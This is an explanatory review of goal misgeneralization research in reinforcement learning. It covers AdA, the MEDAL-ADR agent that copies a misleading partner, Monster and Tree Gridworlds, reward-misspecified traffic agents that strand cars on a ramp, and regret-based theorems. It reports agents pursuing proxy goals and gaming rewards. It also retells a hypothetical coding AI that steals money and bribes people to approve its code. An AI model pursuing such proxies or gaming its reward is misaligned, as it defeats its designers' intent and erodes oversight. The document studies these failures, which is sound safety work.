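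In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from other objects, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. A new player can't know which combination triggers which rule, so it has to experiment.

AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at each task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory until the end of the episode, which in training had between one and six trials. Over billions of steps, meta-reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that the agent learns from experience within an episode. After training, the weights no longer change, so everything AdA learns about a new task has to go into its memory.

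At each step, AdA receives a camera image, its goal, any visible rules, its last action, its last reward, and the time and number of trials remaining. Its memory is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and can use roughly the last 1,800 steps. Bauer and colleagues found that an ordinary recurrent network, which compresses the past into a single running summary, could not adapt in these tasks.

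The single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. A curriculum kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, where it still predicted reward poorly after several trials. The prediction error served as a rough estimate of regret, the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return. The tasks also contained dead ends, which were rules that used up an object the agent needed and could put the goal out of reach for the rest of the trial, so an agent that triggered every rule it could find would do badly.

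### How AdA compares with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and compared its scores with those of a version of AdA that had extra training on the test tasks. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. It continued to improve with up to 13 trials, more than twice the maximum it had in training. With only one trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse.

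They also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, after the people had practiced on 23 others. Because people can't erase their memory of a task, each person attempted each task for only one episode, which had between one and eight trials. Both AdA and the people scored higher with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's. The comparison of overall scores is less reliable because the people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

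AdA's behavior in Wrong Pair Disappears resembles an experiment. In the first trials, it tries different combinations of objects and comes across either the solution or the dead end. In later trials, it collects the right objects more directly. With eight trials, its final score is close to the score of the version with extra training.

AdA failed at some tasks that people could solve. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which AdA would almost never have needed to do in training. Even a human demonstration didn't help. People failed at a task that involved combining eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking them off. AdA could do this when all the rules were visible.

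AdA also did not seem to adjust its exploration to the number of trials it had. Its score in the first trial was the same whether it had one trial or eight, although with eight it could have accepted a lower score at first in order to explore more. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best policy for these tasks or a limitation of the training.

Larger networks adapted better. As the researchers enlarged the Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scores rose fairly steadily, and they rose more when the agent had more trials. Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps had a similar effect. Expanding the pool of tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, especially for the larger of the two networks the researchers compared.

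These gains depended on varied training and on the number of trials in training. When every task took place in the same empty room, networks with more than 42 million Transformer parameters began to do worse. Agents trained with up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials, but those trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory kept adapting over episodes of more than half an hour.

AdA is a small-scale example of training that finds a general method of learning, which Krakovna and her DeepMind colleagues proposed as one route to general capabilities. The method has limits, as Spacer Tool shows, but it works across a vast range of tasks with different rules. AdA is better evidence than the original XLand agents that skills can generalize by helping an agent learn new ones.

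### Why these tests say little about AdA's goal

As in the original XLand, the reward always matches the stated goal. AdA may therefore discover in a new task that its method doesn't work, but never that it should pursue a different goal. None of these tasks is a distinguishing level for "follow the description" and "earn reward", and adding another 25 billion from the same generator would not provide one.

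The results therefore can't show whether goals become more or less reliable with scale. Larger versions of AdA were better at finding out how to satisfy their stated goal, but no test created an incentive to depart from it.

It is also unclear how much AdA relied on observing its reward. The original XLand agents could recognize success without observing reward, and AdA, like them, receives a goal description and a view of the world. When a black cube appears, AdA can see that its experiment worked before it earns any reward. Bauer and colleagues compared versions of AdA with different memories, curricula, sizes and training tasks, but they do not report a version without the reward input.

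AdA came nearest to a goal error in two memory tasks set in the same world, where the left path leads to a black cube and the right path to a yellow one. AdA can see the cube it needs at the start, but not when it has to choose a path. It did worse when its goal was the yellow cube, at least in episodes with few trials, because it tended to go to the black one. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it may have learned during training to prefer black cubes or objects on its left.

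A person then controlled AdA's body in the first trial while AdA received its usual observations. In the second trial, AdA went to the yellow cube and scored close to the maximum possible.

AdA's experience during the episode had overridden a tendency left over from training, which is roughly how we would expect an agent to correct its goal. But AdA may have lost track of the yellow cube and taken its usual turn, in which case the demonstration corrected its route rather than its goal. Its goal description also specified the yellow cube throughout, so the reward only confirmed a goal AdA had already been given. We therefore can't tell whether the reward alone would have changed its course.

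### An agent that learns by following

The agent MEDAL-ADR had no description of the correct solution. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained it in GoalCycle3D, a simulated world with bumpy ground, obstacles and colored spheres. A player earns reward by visiting the spheres in a repeating order that changes from episode to episode. It always gains a point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each incorrect sphere. Following the correct order in reverse scores equally well.

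Suppose there are five spheres and the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and back to 1. A player that follows this order scores 10 points in ten visits. A player that goes 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1 is wrong on every visit after the first, because it never moves between neighbors in the correct order. After ten visits, it has gained one point and lost nine, for a total of −8. A player that picks an order at random has a 1 in 12 chance of picking a correct one.

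Guessing at the order lowers the agent's score, so it helps to watch a partner that follows the correct one. In training, this partner was a scripted bot. The bot disappeared and reappeared at random during the episode, so remembering the route was useful. The agent earned points only for its own visits, not for staying near the bot, but it learned to follow the bot and to continue along the same route when the bot was gone.

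This skill generalized well. The agent could follow a recording of a human player, although it had trained only with bots. After following a route for 900 steps, it could also remember it for several times that long, in episodes longer than any in training. To check that the agent was learning from its partner, Bhoopchand and colleagues had the bot travel the correct circuit in one direction or the other. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed was in the direction the bot had shown it.

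### What happened when the partner was wrong?

Bhoopchand and colleagues then changed what the bot did, plotting the agent's path through a single episode in each case:

| The bot's behavior | The agent's behavior |
|---|---|
| Absent for the whole episode | Failed to solve the task |
| Followed a correct order, then disappeared | Continued in the correct order |
| Followed a correct order, then an incorrect one | Followed the bot in both |
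| Followed an incorrect order, then disappeared | Continued in the incorrect order |

In the last two cases, the agent observed the penalties but did not change its behavior. In the last case, it kept repeating the wrong order even without a partner to follow, so its apparent goal is closer to "do what the partner did" than to "stay near the partner".

Shah and colleagues tested the same agent in 100 randomly generated worlds, each 32 meters on a side with obstacles and five spheres. They paired it with each of several partners, including an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert competently and scored far worse than a random policy would have.

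This is the same agent that merely got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this environment usually scores 0 or 1 because it rarely enters many spheres. The agent with the anti-expert could still navigate around obstacles and reach one sphere after another, so it collected many more penalties. These scores illustrate Langosco and colleagues' point that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

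However, the size of the loss depends on the partner. The anti-expert was wrong at every step, so this test shows how badly such an agent can do. The agent would have lost much less with a partner that was only occasionally wrong.

Unlike the coin and cheese examples, this failure came from a project with another purpose, which was to build an agent that learns from others. Bhoopchand and colleagues reported the agent's copying of wrong demonstrations as a safety limitation. One of them, Edward Hughes, told Shah and colleagues about it, and they describe it as found "in the wild". It is good evidence that goal misgeneralization can arise when nobody has set up the training to produce it. But we can infer little from it about how often this happens, because Shah and colleagues heard about it as an example of failure, and there is no count of similar agents that did not fail.

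### Did the agent lack the skill to do better?

Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal, which is not obviously true of MEDAL-ADR. It could not solve the task without a partner, so it may not have been able to discover the correct order when its only partner was an anti-expert. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving around the environment and imitating another agent, neither of which is enough to find an order by experiment.

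The agent could have done better without that skill, though, just by not entering spheres once the penalties began. Agents trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored zero, much better than MEDAL-ADR scored by following the anti-expert.

The case where the bot changed partway through is stronger evidence. The agent had followed a correct order for 900 steps and earned points for it. When the bot disappeared after those steps, the agent continued correctly on its own, so it could remember and use the order. When the bot stayed but switched to an incorrect order, the agent followed it, even though it seems to have had the knowledge and skill to keep scoring.

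The published plot of this switch shows only one episode. Repeating the test over many worlds would show how often the agent leaves its partner and how many penalties it takes before doing so. If the partner is an anti-expert from the start, the agent must both recognize that the partner is wrong and discover what is right. Changing the partner's behavior partway through removes most of the second problem.

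### Why did it learn to trust its partner?

Bhoopchand and colleagues found the failure unsurprising because the agent had trained only with nearly perfect experts. Following one of them would rarely have led to a series of penalties, so the agent had little reason to learn how to respond to one. They suggested training with more varied partners, including some with different objectives.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained the agent's network to predict where its partner was, giving this task a weight of 10 relative to the main objective of earning reward. They call the prediction error the attention loss. This training may have favored the proxy goal by making the partner's position one of the easiest things for the network to use.

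But the agent also needed the attention loss to learn anything useful. Without it, the agent ignored the bot and scored zero. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, suggests that a simpler environment or a better learning algorithm might make the attention loss unnecessary. An agent that learned to follow without the loss would be a fairer test of how much the loss contributes to misplaced trust.

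A second experiment suggests that the attention loss doesn't make an agent permanently dependent on the bot it follows. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent with the same loss in small, flat worlds with only four spheres. It first learned to move around, then to follow the bot, and then to remember the route. With further training, it learned to find the correct order by trial and error and no longer needed the bot. It also scored higher than the bot, which wasted time by going to the center of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

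This agent had learned to use feedback to find out what earned reward. MEDAL-ADR did not reach that stage, probably because of its curriculum. To see how the curriculum could have this effect, we need the measure of learning from a partner that Bhoopchand and colleagues used to control it:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

CT stands for cultural transmission, their term for passing knowledge from one individual to another. E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score when the expert is present for the whole episode, A_solo is its score when the expert is absent throughout, and A_half is its score when the expert is present for only the first half.

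Suppose the expert scores 20:

- An agent that can follow but not remember scores 20 with the expert, 0 alone and 10 when the expert leaves halfway. Its CT is 0.75.
- An agent that can also remember scores 20, 0 and 20. Its CT is 1.
- An agent that can find the order by itself scores 20 in all three cases. Its CT is 0.

An agent that no longer needs its partner therefore gets the lowest of these three values, though it may be the most capable. CT makes sense as a measure of learning from others, but the curriculum also used it to choose the training tasks. The curriculum made the worlds harder when CT was high and easier when CT was low, which kept CT between about 0.75 and 0.85 for MEDAL-ADR.

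In a simpler version of this experiment, the curriculum changed only the size of the world. The worlds began at 16 meters across, as in the training that produced the independent agent, and grew to 37 meters. CT stayed above 0.7, and the agent did not go on to find the order by itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to the steady supply of new tasks. In larger worlds, the player also has to travel further to try another sphere after a wrong guess, so following remains relatively attractive.

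The designers wanted an agent that keeps learning from its partner as the tasks get harder, and they got one. But they may also have kept it at a stage where it had not learned to check whether the partner was right.

We don't know whether the independent agent would have resisted an anti-expert. It could find the order alone, but it might still have followed a bot if paired with one. Its task was also easier, since a random guess is right a third of the time with four spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues do not report pairing it with a misleading bot, which would directly test whether an agent that learns to experiment also learns when to stop trusting its partner.

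### Access to feedback is not enough

AdA and MEDAL-ADR both have a memory, observe their past reward, and keep the same weights after training, but their training gave them different incentives to use feedback. AdA often faced tasks where its first approach was wrong and it could do better in the next trial by changing it. MEDAL-ADR could nearly always do well by copying its partner. It had access to information that its partner was wrong, but training had never made it use that information to change what it was pursuing.

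This comparison can't isolate the cause, since the two agents also have different networks, tasks and information about their goals. The comparison between the two kinds of training in GoalCycle3D is better evidence, because those agents had the same kind of network and reward input. They learned either to experiment or to rely on a partner, depending on which tasks they trained on.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also looked at activity in MEDAL-ADR's memory. One artificial neuron indicated whether a partner was present. Another was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the visit earned reward. This fits the idea that the agent kept track of its partner and its visits more than its score. But the researchers don't report searching for neurons that tracked reward, so the network may have had some.

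The idea that reward lets an agent correct its goal also has a conceptual problem. If an agent stops following its partner because it is losing points, then following was only a means to a goal it already had, something like getting points. An agent whose goal really was to copy its partner could notice every penalty and have no reason to stop. Yudkowsky's point that a wrong goal need not cause any failed predictions applies within an episode as well as in training.

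Observing reward can therefore help an agent with the right underlying goal discard a bad method. It can also help an agent that pursues reward itself, though that agent would behave as intended only while the reward signal matched what the designers wanted. More information is not enough to correct an agent that has come to value the proxy for its own sake. We often can't identify which kind of agent we have from its behavior in a single environment, because all three can do equally well when following the partner also scores points and satisfies the designers.

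### A test with conflicting signals

An experimenter could separate some of these cases by giving AdA a goal description that conflicts with its reward, such as telling it to hold a black cube but rewarding it for holding a yellow sphere. Both objects should be easy to reach, and there should be no hidden rules, so that a failure to pick up either would suggest confusion rather than a lack of skill.

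The agent would also need to learn that the sphere earns reward, which it might never do if it went straight to the cube. Bauer and colleagues' demonstration method could solve this. In the first trial, a script would control the agent's body and pick up each object in turn, so the agent would observe no reward with the cube and steady reward with the sphere. The agent would then take control for the remaining trials, and the experimenter would record how long it held each object and how long it held neither.

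The experiment needs some controls:

1. The description and the reward both specify the cube, and then both specify the sphere. This checks that the agent can get either object when nothing conflicts.
2. The demonstration picks up the objects in the opposite order in half the episodes. Otherwise, the agent might choose the sphere only because it saw it last.
3. The agent plays ordinary tasks with hidden rules while its reward input stays at zero. If its scores don't fall, it probably wasn't using that input in the first place.

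If the agent switches to the sphere, that would suggest it used the description mainly as a clue to what earns reward, as a forum commenter suspected of the original XLand agents. If it keeps choosing the cube, and the third control shows that it uses its reward input elsewhere, it is probably following the description even when doing so earns it less reward.

Either choice could be the one its designers want. The agent should switch to following the reward if the description contains a mistake and the reward reflects their real intention, but it should keep to the description if the reward signal is faulty or someone has tampered with it. AdA couldn't have learned from training which signal to trust because the two always agreed, so the test would mainly reveal its inductive bias.

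No one appears to have published a test like this, either for AdA or for the open-ended agents of 2025 and 2026. AdA's full training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialized chips, so repeating it would take a lot of compute. An experimenter could use less by running the test in XLand-MiniGrid, a much faster gridworld modeled on XLand 2.0, with similar goals and production rules. Agents there normally have to infer the goal from reward, so the experimenter would first need to train them with a goal description.

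A further experiment could test whether agents can learn to revise their goals in general. In some training tasks, the description would give the wrong color for the target object, but the reward would be correct. An agent that observes its reward would probably learn to check the color. The experimenter would then test it on descriptions that give the wrong shape, or that specify holding an object when the reward is for standing near it. If the agent corrects only colors, it has learned another narrow skill, but if it also corrects shapes and relations, which were always described correctly in training, it has learned to treat the whole description as possibly wrong.

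## Can an agent's own progress make its goal fail?

In most of the failures so far, a person changed the agent's situation by moving the coin or replacing the expert with a misleading partner. A stronger prediction, closer to Soares's sharp left turn, is that agents will cause such changes themselves. As an agent gets better at its task, it reaches situations it never met while learning, and a badly learned goal stops producing good behavior there.

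Shah and colleagues built two small gridworlds with this structure. In one, an agent destroys the monsters that made its shields useful. In the other, an agent becomes good enough at chopping trees to wipe them out.

### Shields without monsters

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and its shield count. It gains a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. The monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't outrun them for long.

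Shields never earn points and are useful only while there are monsters, so the best policy is to collect mostly shields at first and mostly apples once the monsters are gone.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents on each of three episode lengths, 25, 100 and 200 steps, for at least 3 billion steps in total. For each length, they discarded the best and worst agents and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and they collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to prevent this. Those agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random.

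Some monsters are almost always left during the first 25 steps, so in short episodes an agent that always prefers shields to apples behaves nearly the same as one that prefers shields only while there are monsters. The agents' rewards could have distinguished these goals, since the agents ate some apples and earned points for them, and shields never earned any. But a policy that always preferred shields still did well in training.

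The 25-step agents learned a goal partway between the two. They collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, but they did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as collecting apples and shields. That description is loose, because almost any agent that collects both would fit some weighting of the two. The better evidence of an unintended goal is that the agents changed their behavior too little when the last monster disappeared.

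The agents did not learn during the test, but the monsters disappeared because the agents had already become good at destroying them. Suppose two agents have the same excessive preference for shields, and one destroys all the monsters by step 150 and the other by step 50. In a 200-step episode, the preference is a mistake for the first agent's last 50 steps and the second agent's last 150. The more skilled agent makes the mistake for three times as long, although its goal is no worse. Shah and colleagues did not compare agents of different skill, but their setup shows how greater skill could prolong the mistake.

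### An agent that runs out of trees

In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning and the world never resets. The grid is 10 by 10 and holds up to ten trees. Chopping a tree earns one point and removes it. When there are fewer than ten trees, the probability that a new one grows is:

r = max( r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max) )

Here n is the number of trees standing and n_max is 10. In the main experiment, r_max was 0.3 and r_min was one in a million. The formula gives these rates:

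| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Cutting the forest from nine trees to five slows regrowth by only about a fifth, but cutting down the last tree makes the wait for a new one more than 80,000 times longer. An agent can therefore become greedier for some time with little effect on regrowth, then lose nearly all its future harvest by cutting down the last tree. In the long run it can't chop trees faster than they grow, so the best policy is to leave most of them standing.

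Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of this world at once, all feeding experience to a single policy. At various points in training they measured the agent's affinity for trees:

affinity = (agent's score − random score) / (greedy score − random score)

An affinity of 0 means the agent chops about as much as a random player, and 1 means it chops as much as a player that always goes for the trees. Affinity was measured separately for each number of trees from one to ten, in test episodes where a new tree immediately replaced each one the agent chopped.

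The agent went through four stages:

1. It moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids had ten trees.
2. It learned to chop, and its reward rose to a peak. It still went for trees when only one to three were left, so most grids lost all their trees. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time.
3. It learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recovered.
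4. It learned to chop very little when there were six trees or fewer and to chop readily when there were seven or more. Most grids then had between six and nine trees.

These stages come from one randomly chosen run, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in the others.

While the agent was unskilled, any improvement in chopping raised its reward, whether its goal was to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. The two goals required different behavior only once the agent could chop faster than the trees grew back. The agent's own improvement caused this difference, without anyone changing the environment.

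The affinity test also helps separate two effects of the agent's improvement. The untrained agent would have done little harm in a grid with two trees, because it could barely chop, and it seldom saw such a grid. By the second stage, the agent could chop well enough to endanger small forests, and it had also started to reduce larger forests to that size by chopping.

Recovery was possible only because trees could still grow in an empty grid. A tree would take a million steps on average to appear in any one empty grid, but with 256 empty grids running together, one would appear somewhere about every 3,900 steps. If the agent left it standing, a second would follow in about 12 steps. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees and never recovered. The reward function was as correct as before, but the agent had no way to earn more reward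 or learn from it.

### Was the goal wrong, or only the plan?

One could object that the tree-chopping agent had the right goal all along, because its designers rewarded it for chopping trees and it did so. Perhaps it had not learned that an empty grid stays empty, which would make this a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues treat everything up to the peak in reward as training and everything after it as the test. They list the agent's capability as chopping trees at a given speed. By that description, the agent could have chopped more slowly without any new skill, so its goal was at fault. But an agent must learn how trees regrow to know when to slow down, and this one had little experience of nearly empty grids.

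Their tuning test could help settle this. An experimenter would take the agent at its peak, put it in grids with two or three trees, and see how quickly it learned restraint. We can't tell from the slow recovery in the actual experiment, because for much of that time the agent had almost no trees to practice on.

Tree Gridworld is therefore good evidence that competence can produce a distribution shift, but weaker evidence that the agent had the wrong goal. Monster Gridworld shows a misplaced preference more clearly, but the agents faced the new situation only because the experimenters made the episodes longer.

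### How success changes what an agent meets

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses Krueger and colleagues' term "auto-induced distribution shift" for cases where a system pursuing reward changes its own data through its behavior. The survey treats this as a separate problem from goal misgeneralization, in which the training and test distributions are given in advance. Both problems occur in the two gridworlds, where the agent's behavior causes the shift and the shift then exposes the agent's goal.

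This mechanism could make goal failures more common in capable agents even if their goals are no worse. A stronger agent changes more of its world, so it is more likely to remove whatever made a proxy goal useful in training. Someone who tests an agent only while it is weak may never see the proxy fail, because the agent leaves its world mostly unchanged.

But success causes problems only under certain conditions. The agents trained on 100-step episodes also destroyed their monsters, but they did so during training, when they could still learn what to do next. The tree-chopping agent learned to limit its chopping as long as trees could grow back. In both worlds, continued feedback after the agent succeeded led to good behavior, except where the damage was permanent.

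Both agents also improved at only one narrow skill, whereas Soares's argument is about general ability. Shah and colleagues illustrate the more general case with a story about a future AI that writes code and has learned the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts it. At first, it does this best by writing useful code. As it learns more about the world, it finds that it could instead steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues say the story is quite implausible as written and is meant only as an illustration.

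In the story, the button and the people are the same as before, but the system has discovered new options. The agents in both gridworlds, by contrast, changed the world with actions they had used from the start and did not discover a completely different way to reach their goal.

### What happens with more training?

Training an agent for longer is one way to make it more capable. Several experiments have measured how this affects the agent's goal, and in most of them the goal improved.

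In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an empty room of 11 by 11 squares. In one setting, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to take shortest paths to the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. It kept each of the first two policies for a long time, then changed quite suddenly.

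A designer who stopped training early would have had a corner-seeking agent, while one who continued would have had a cheese-seeking one. Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a theory of an idealized learner, which favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of:

F ≈ n × G + λ × log n

Here n is the number of episodes observed, G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures its complexity. When n is small, a simple policy can be favored despite its higher regret. As n grows, n × G grows much faster than λ × log n, so a more complex policy is favored if it has lower regret. In 25 training runs, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, as the theory predicts.

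The formula also shows when more training won't help. If the cheese is always in the corner, as it was for some of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, going to the corner has no regret, so the simpler policy keeps its advantage however large n becomes. The theory describes an idealized learner rather than the algorithm that trained the mouse. Crossing an empty room also takes little skill, so the experiment is better evidence of how goals change than of how skills and goals compare.

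Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze where the cheese nearly always lay on a dish during training. When about one training level in a thousand had the cheese away from the dish, agents trained in the standard way still tended to go for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped as training continued toward 1.5 billion steps. Below that rate, the rarer these levels were, the less the extra training helped.

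Longer training therefore seems to improve an agent's goal when the agent regularly meets situations that expose the goal's flaws. The 25-step agents in Monster Gridworld rarely met such situations, and they still preferred shields too strongly after 3 billion training steps.

### What happens with larger networks?

The best-known results on capability and misbehavior in reinforcement learning come from agents with a faulty reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine rewards that differed from what the designers wanted, and varied the size of the networks by a factor of a hundred or more. With five of the nine rewards, performance on the true objective fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size.

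In one case, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This left the passengers there stuck but kept the average speed high, because the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving fast.

This is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization, because the agents did what their reward encouraged. It supports Ngo and colleagues' point that greater skill can make a wrong objective more harmful, but it doesn't show that larger networks are more likely to learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. Greater skill also didn't always do harm. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true objective.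 Larger networks generally flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score.

Other work varies the size of the network but gives the agent its goal. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) compared networks of 4 and 64 layers in a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from its target. The shallow network rated positions by their straight-line distance to the target, even through a wall, while the deep one had learned the shape of the maze. This improvement in skill might also remove some apparent errors in goals. Mini and colleagues' maze agent seemed to prefer cheese that was close in a straight line, and a network that judged routes better might not have that preference.

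Shah and colleagues also point out that larger models, more data and more computing power often make systems more robust, which would be a reason to expect goals to improve with scale. But no published experiment appears to have trained reinforcement learning agents of different sizes with a correct reward and then measured which goal they learned. DeepMind trained AdA at many sizes but did not test its goal this way. Brown and Young measured the preferences of 298 maze agents across 276 pairs of objects, but every agent had the same design and 4.8 million parameters.

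Repeating their test with networks of several sizes would be a good start. The experimenter would need to include pairs of objects that distinguish the intended goal from a likely proxy, and to check that the smaller networks could reach either object.

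## Does more varied training make agents learn the intended goal?

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin. Whether more variety would have helped them depends on what varies.

Moving walls, pits and monsters between training levels changes what an agent has to do to reach its target, which builds skill. Moving the coin away from the end of the level separates the intended goal (the coin) from a proxy (the end of the level). Only with this second kind of variety does an agent that heads for the end earn less than one that heads for the coin. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the variety built into Procgen was not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, and that agents needed "diversity of a different sort".

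### How far does the target have to move?

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents trained with random coins in just 2% of levels missed the coin and ran on to the end far less often than agents trained with the coin always in the same place. Larger shares helped more. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is only 2,000, so the remedy required changing relatively few levels in this game.

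Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed at random in only the rightmost 20% of each level, and in tests the agent could get coins anywhere in the level.

The maze agents needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region at the top right where the cheese could appear in training. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the corner was no longer a reliable sign of cheese. With a five-by-five region, the cheese is in the corner square in only about one maze in 25.

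The difference may arise because a rule that handles small changes in the target's position during training generalizes better in CoinRun than in the maze. A maze agent can succeed in every training maze by going to the top right area and then looking for cheese nearby. This rule can fail when the cheese is at the bottom left, because the route to the corner may never pass it. A CoinRun agent can succeed in training by going right until it sees the coin and then getting it. This rule still works when the coin is elsewhere, because the agent starts at the far left and will come across the coin on its way.

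On this explanation, moving the cheese a little rules out "go to the corner" but leaves a slightly more complicated proxy that fits the training just as well. A level that separates the intended goal from one proxy may therefore not separate it from another. No one seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits what Mini and colleagues saw in their maze agent, which had a strong tendency to head for the corner and a separate attraction to nearby cheese.

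### What does a wrong goal cost in training?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when training can tolerate a proxy goal. Their analysis uses regret, or how far a policy falls short of the best possible return:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level under the intended goal, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose cheese is worth one point, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, and the shortest path to it takes 50 steps. Then the best possible return is about 0.95. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.95. If walls cut off the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so every mouse's regret is 0.

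A level counts as distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy has regret above C under the intended goal. In all other levels, such an agent has no regret. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. In practice it stops a little short of the optimum, by an amount we can call ε. The first theorem says that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with both of these properties:

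V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC

The policy is good enough to pass training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than βC on the intended goal.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum. An agent that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner loses nothing in the other 99% of levels and at most 1 point in each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, which is within the 0.02 limit. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, with a margin of 0.8, the same agent loses more than 0.72 on average.

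We can extend this calculation to other shares. Average regret in training is α times the average regret in distinguishing levels, plus a contribution from the other levels that can't be negative. If the total is at most ε, the average regret in distinguishing levels can be at most ε/α. With ε at 0.02, this gives:

| Distinguishing levels in training | Largest average loss in those levels that training tolerates |
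|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (the whole return) |
| 2% | 1 (the whole return) |
| 5% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.1 |

The tolerated loss falls as the levels become more common or as training gets closer to the optimum. This is one reason longer training can correct an agent's goal, as it did for the agents that learned to stop going for the dish.

The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible. It does not show that training will produce the bad policy rather than one of the many good ones that also pass, because that depends on the network's inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for.

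### Training against the worst case

The alternative is to judge a policy by the levels where it does worst. Imagine an adversary that sees the policy and chooses whatever distribution of levels gives it the highest regret. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy that minimizes this worst-case regret:

minimize over π: max G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels. The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues says that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, then for any deployment distribution made up of those levels:

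V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε

If an agent can see the whole level, some policy is perfect in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on any distribution of levels the adversary could choose. Deployment is one of those distributions, so the agent's regret there is also at most 0.02. The corner-seeking agent would fail this standard, because the adversary could show it only mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

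The guarantee holds however rare distinguishing levels are in training, and designers don't need to know which proxy to worry about, because the objective already requires good performance in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under all possible distributions must satisfy this objective. Finding such a policy is the hard part, and the theorem doesn't provide a method.

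Training to minimize worst-case regret also guarantees less when an agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two levels look identical, with cheese behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse can open only one door. No policy can do better than a worst-case regret of 0.5. An agent could then have regret of up to 0.5 in ordinary mazes, where the cheese is in plain view, without raising its worst-case regret. This matters for agents like those in XLand, which see only what is in front of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective could keep reducing regret in the other levels after the worst case stops improving.

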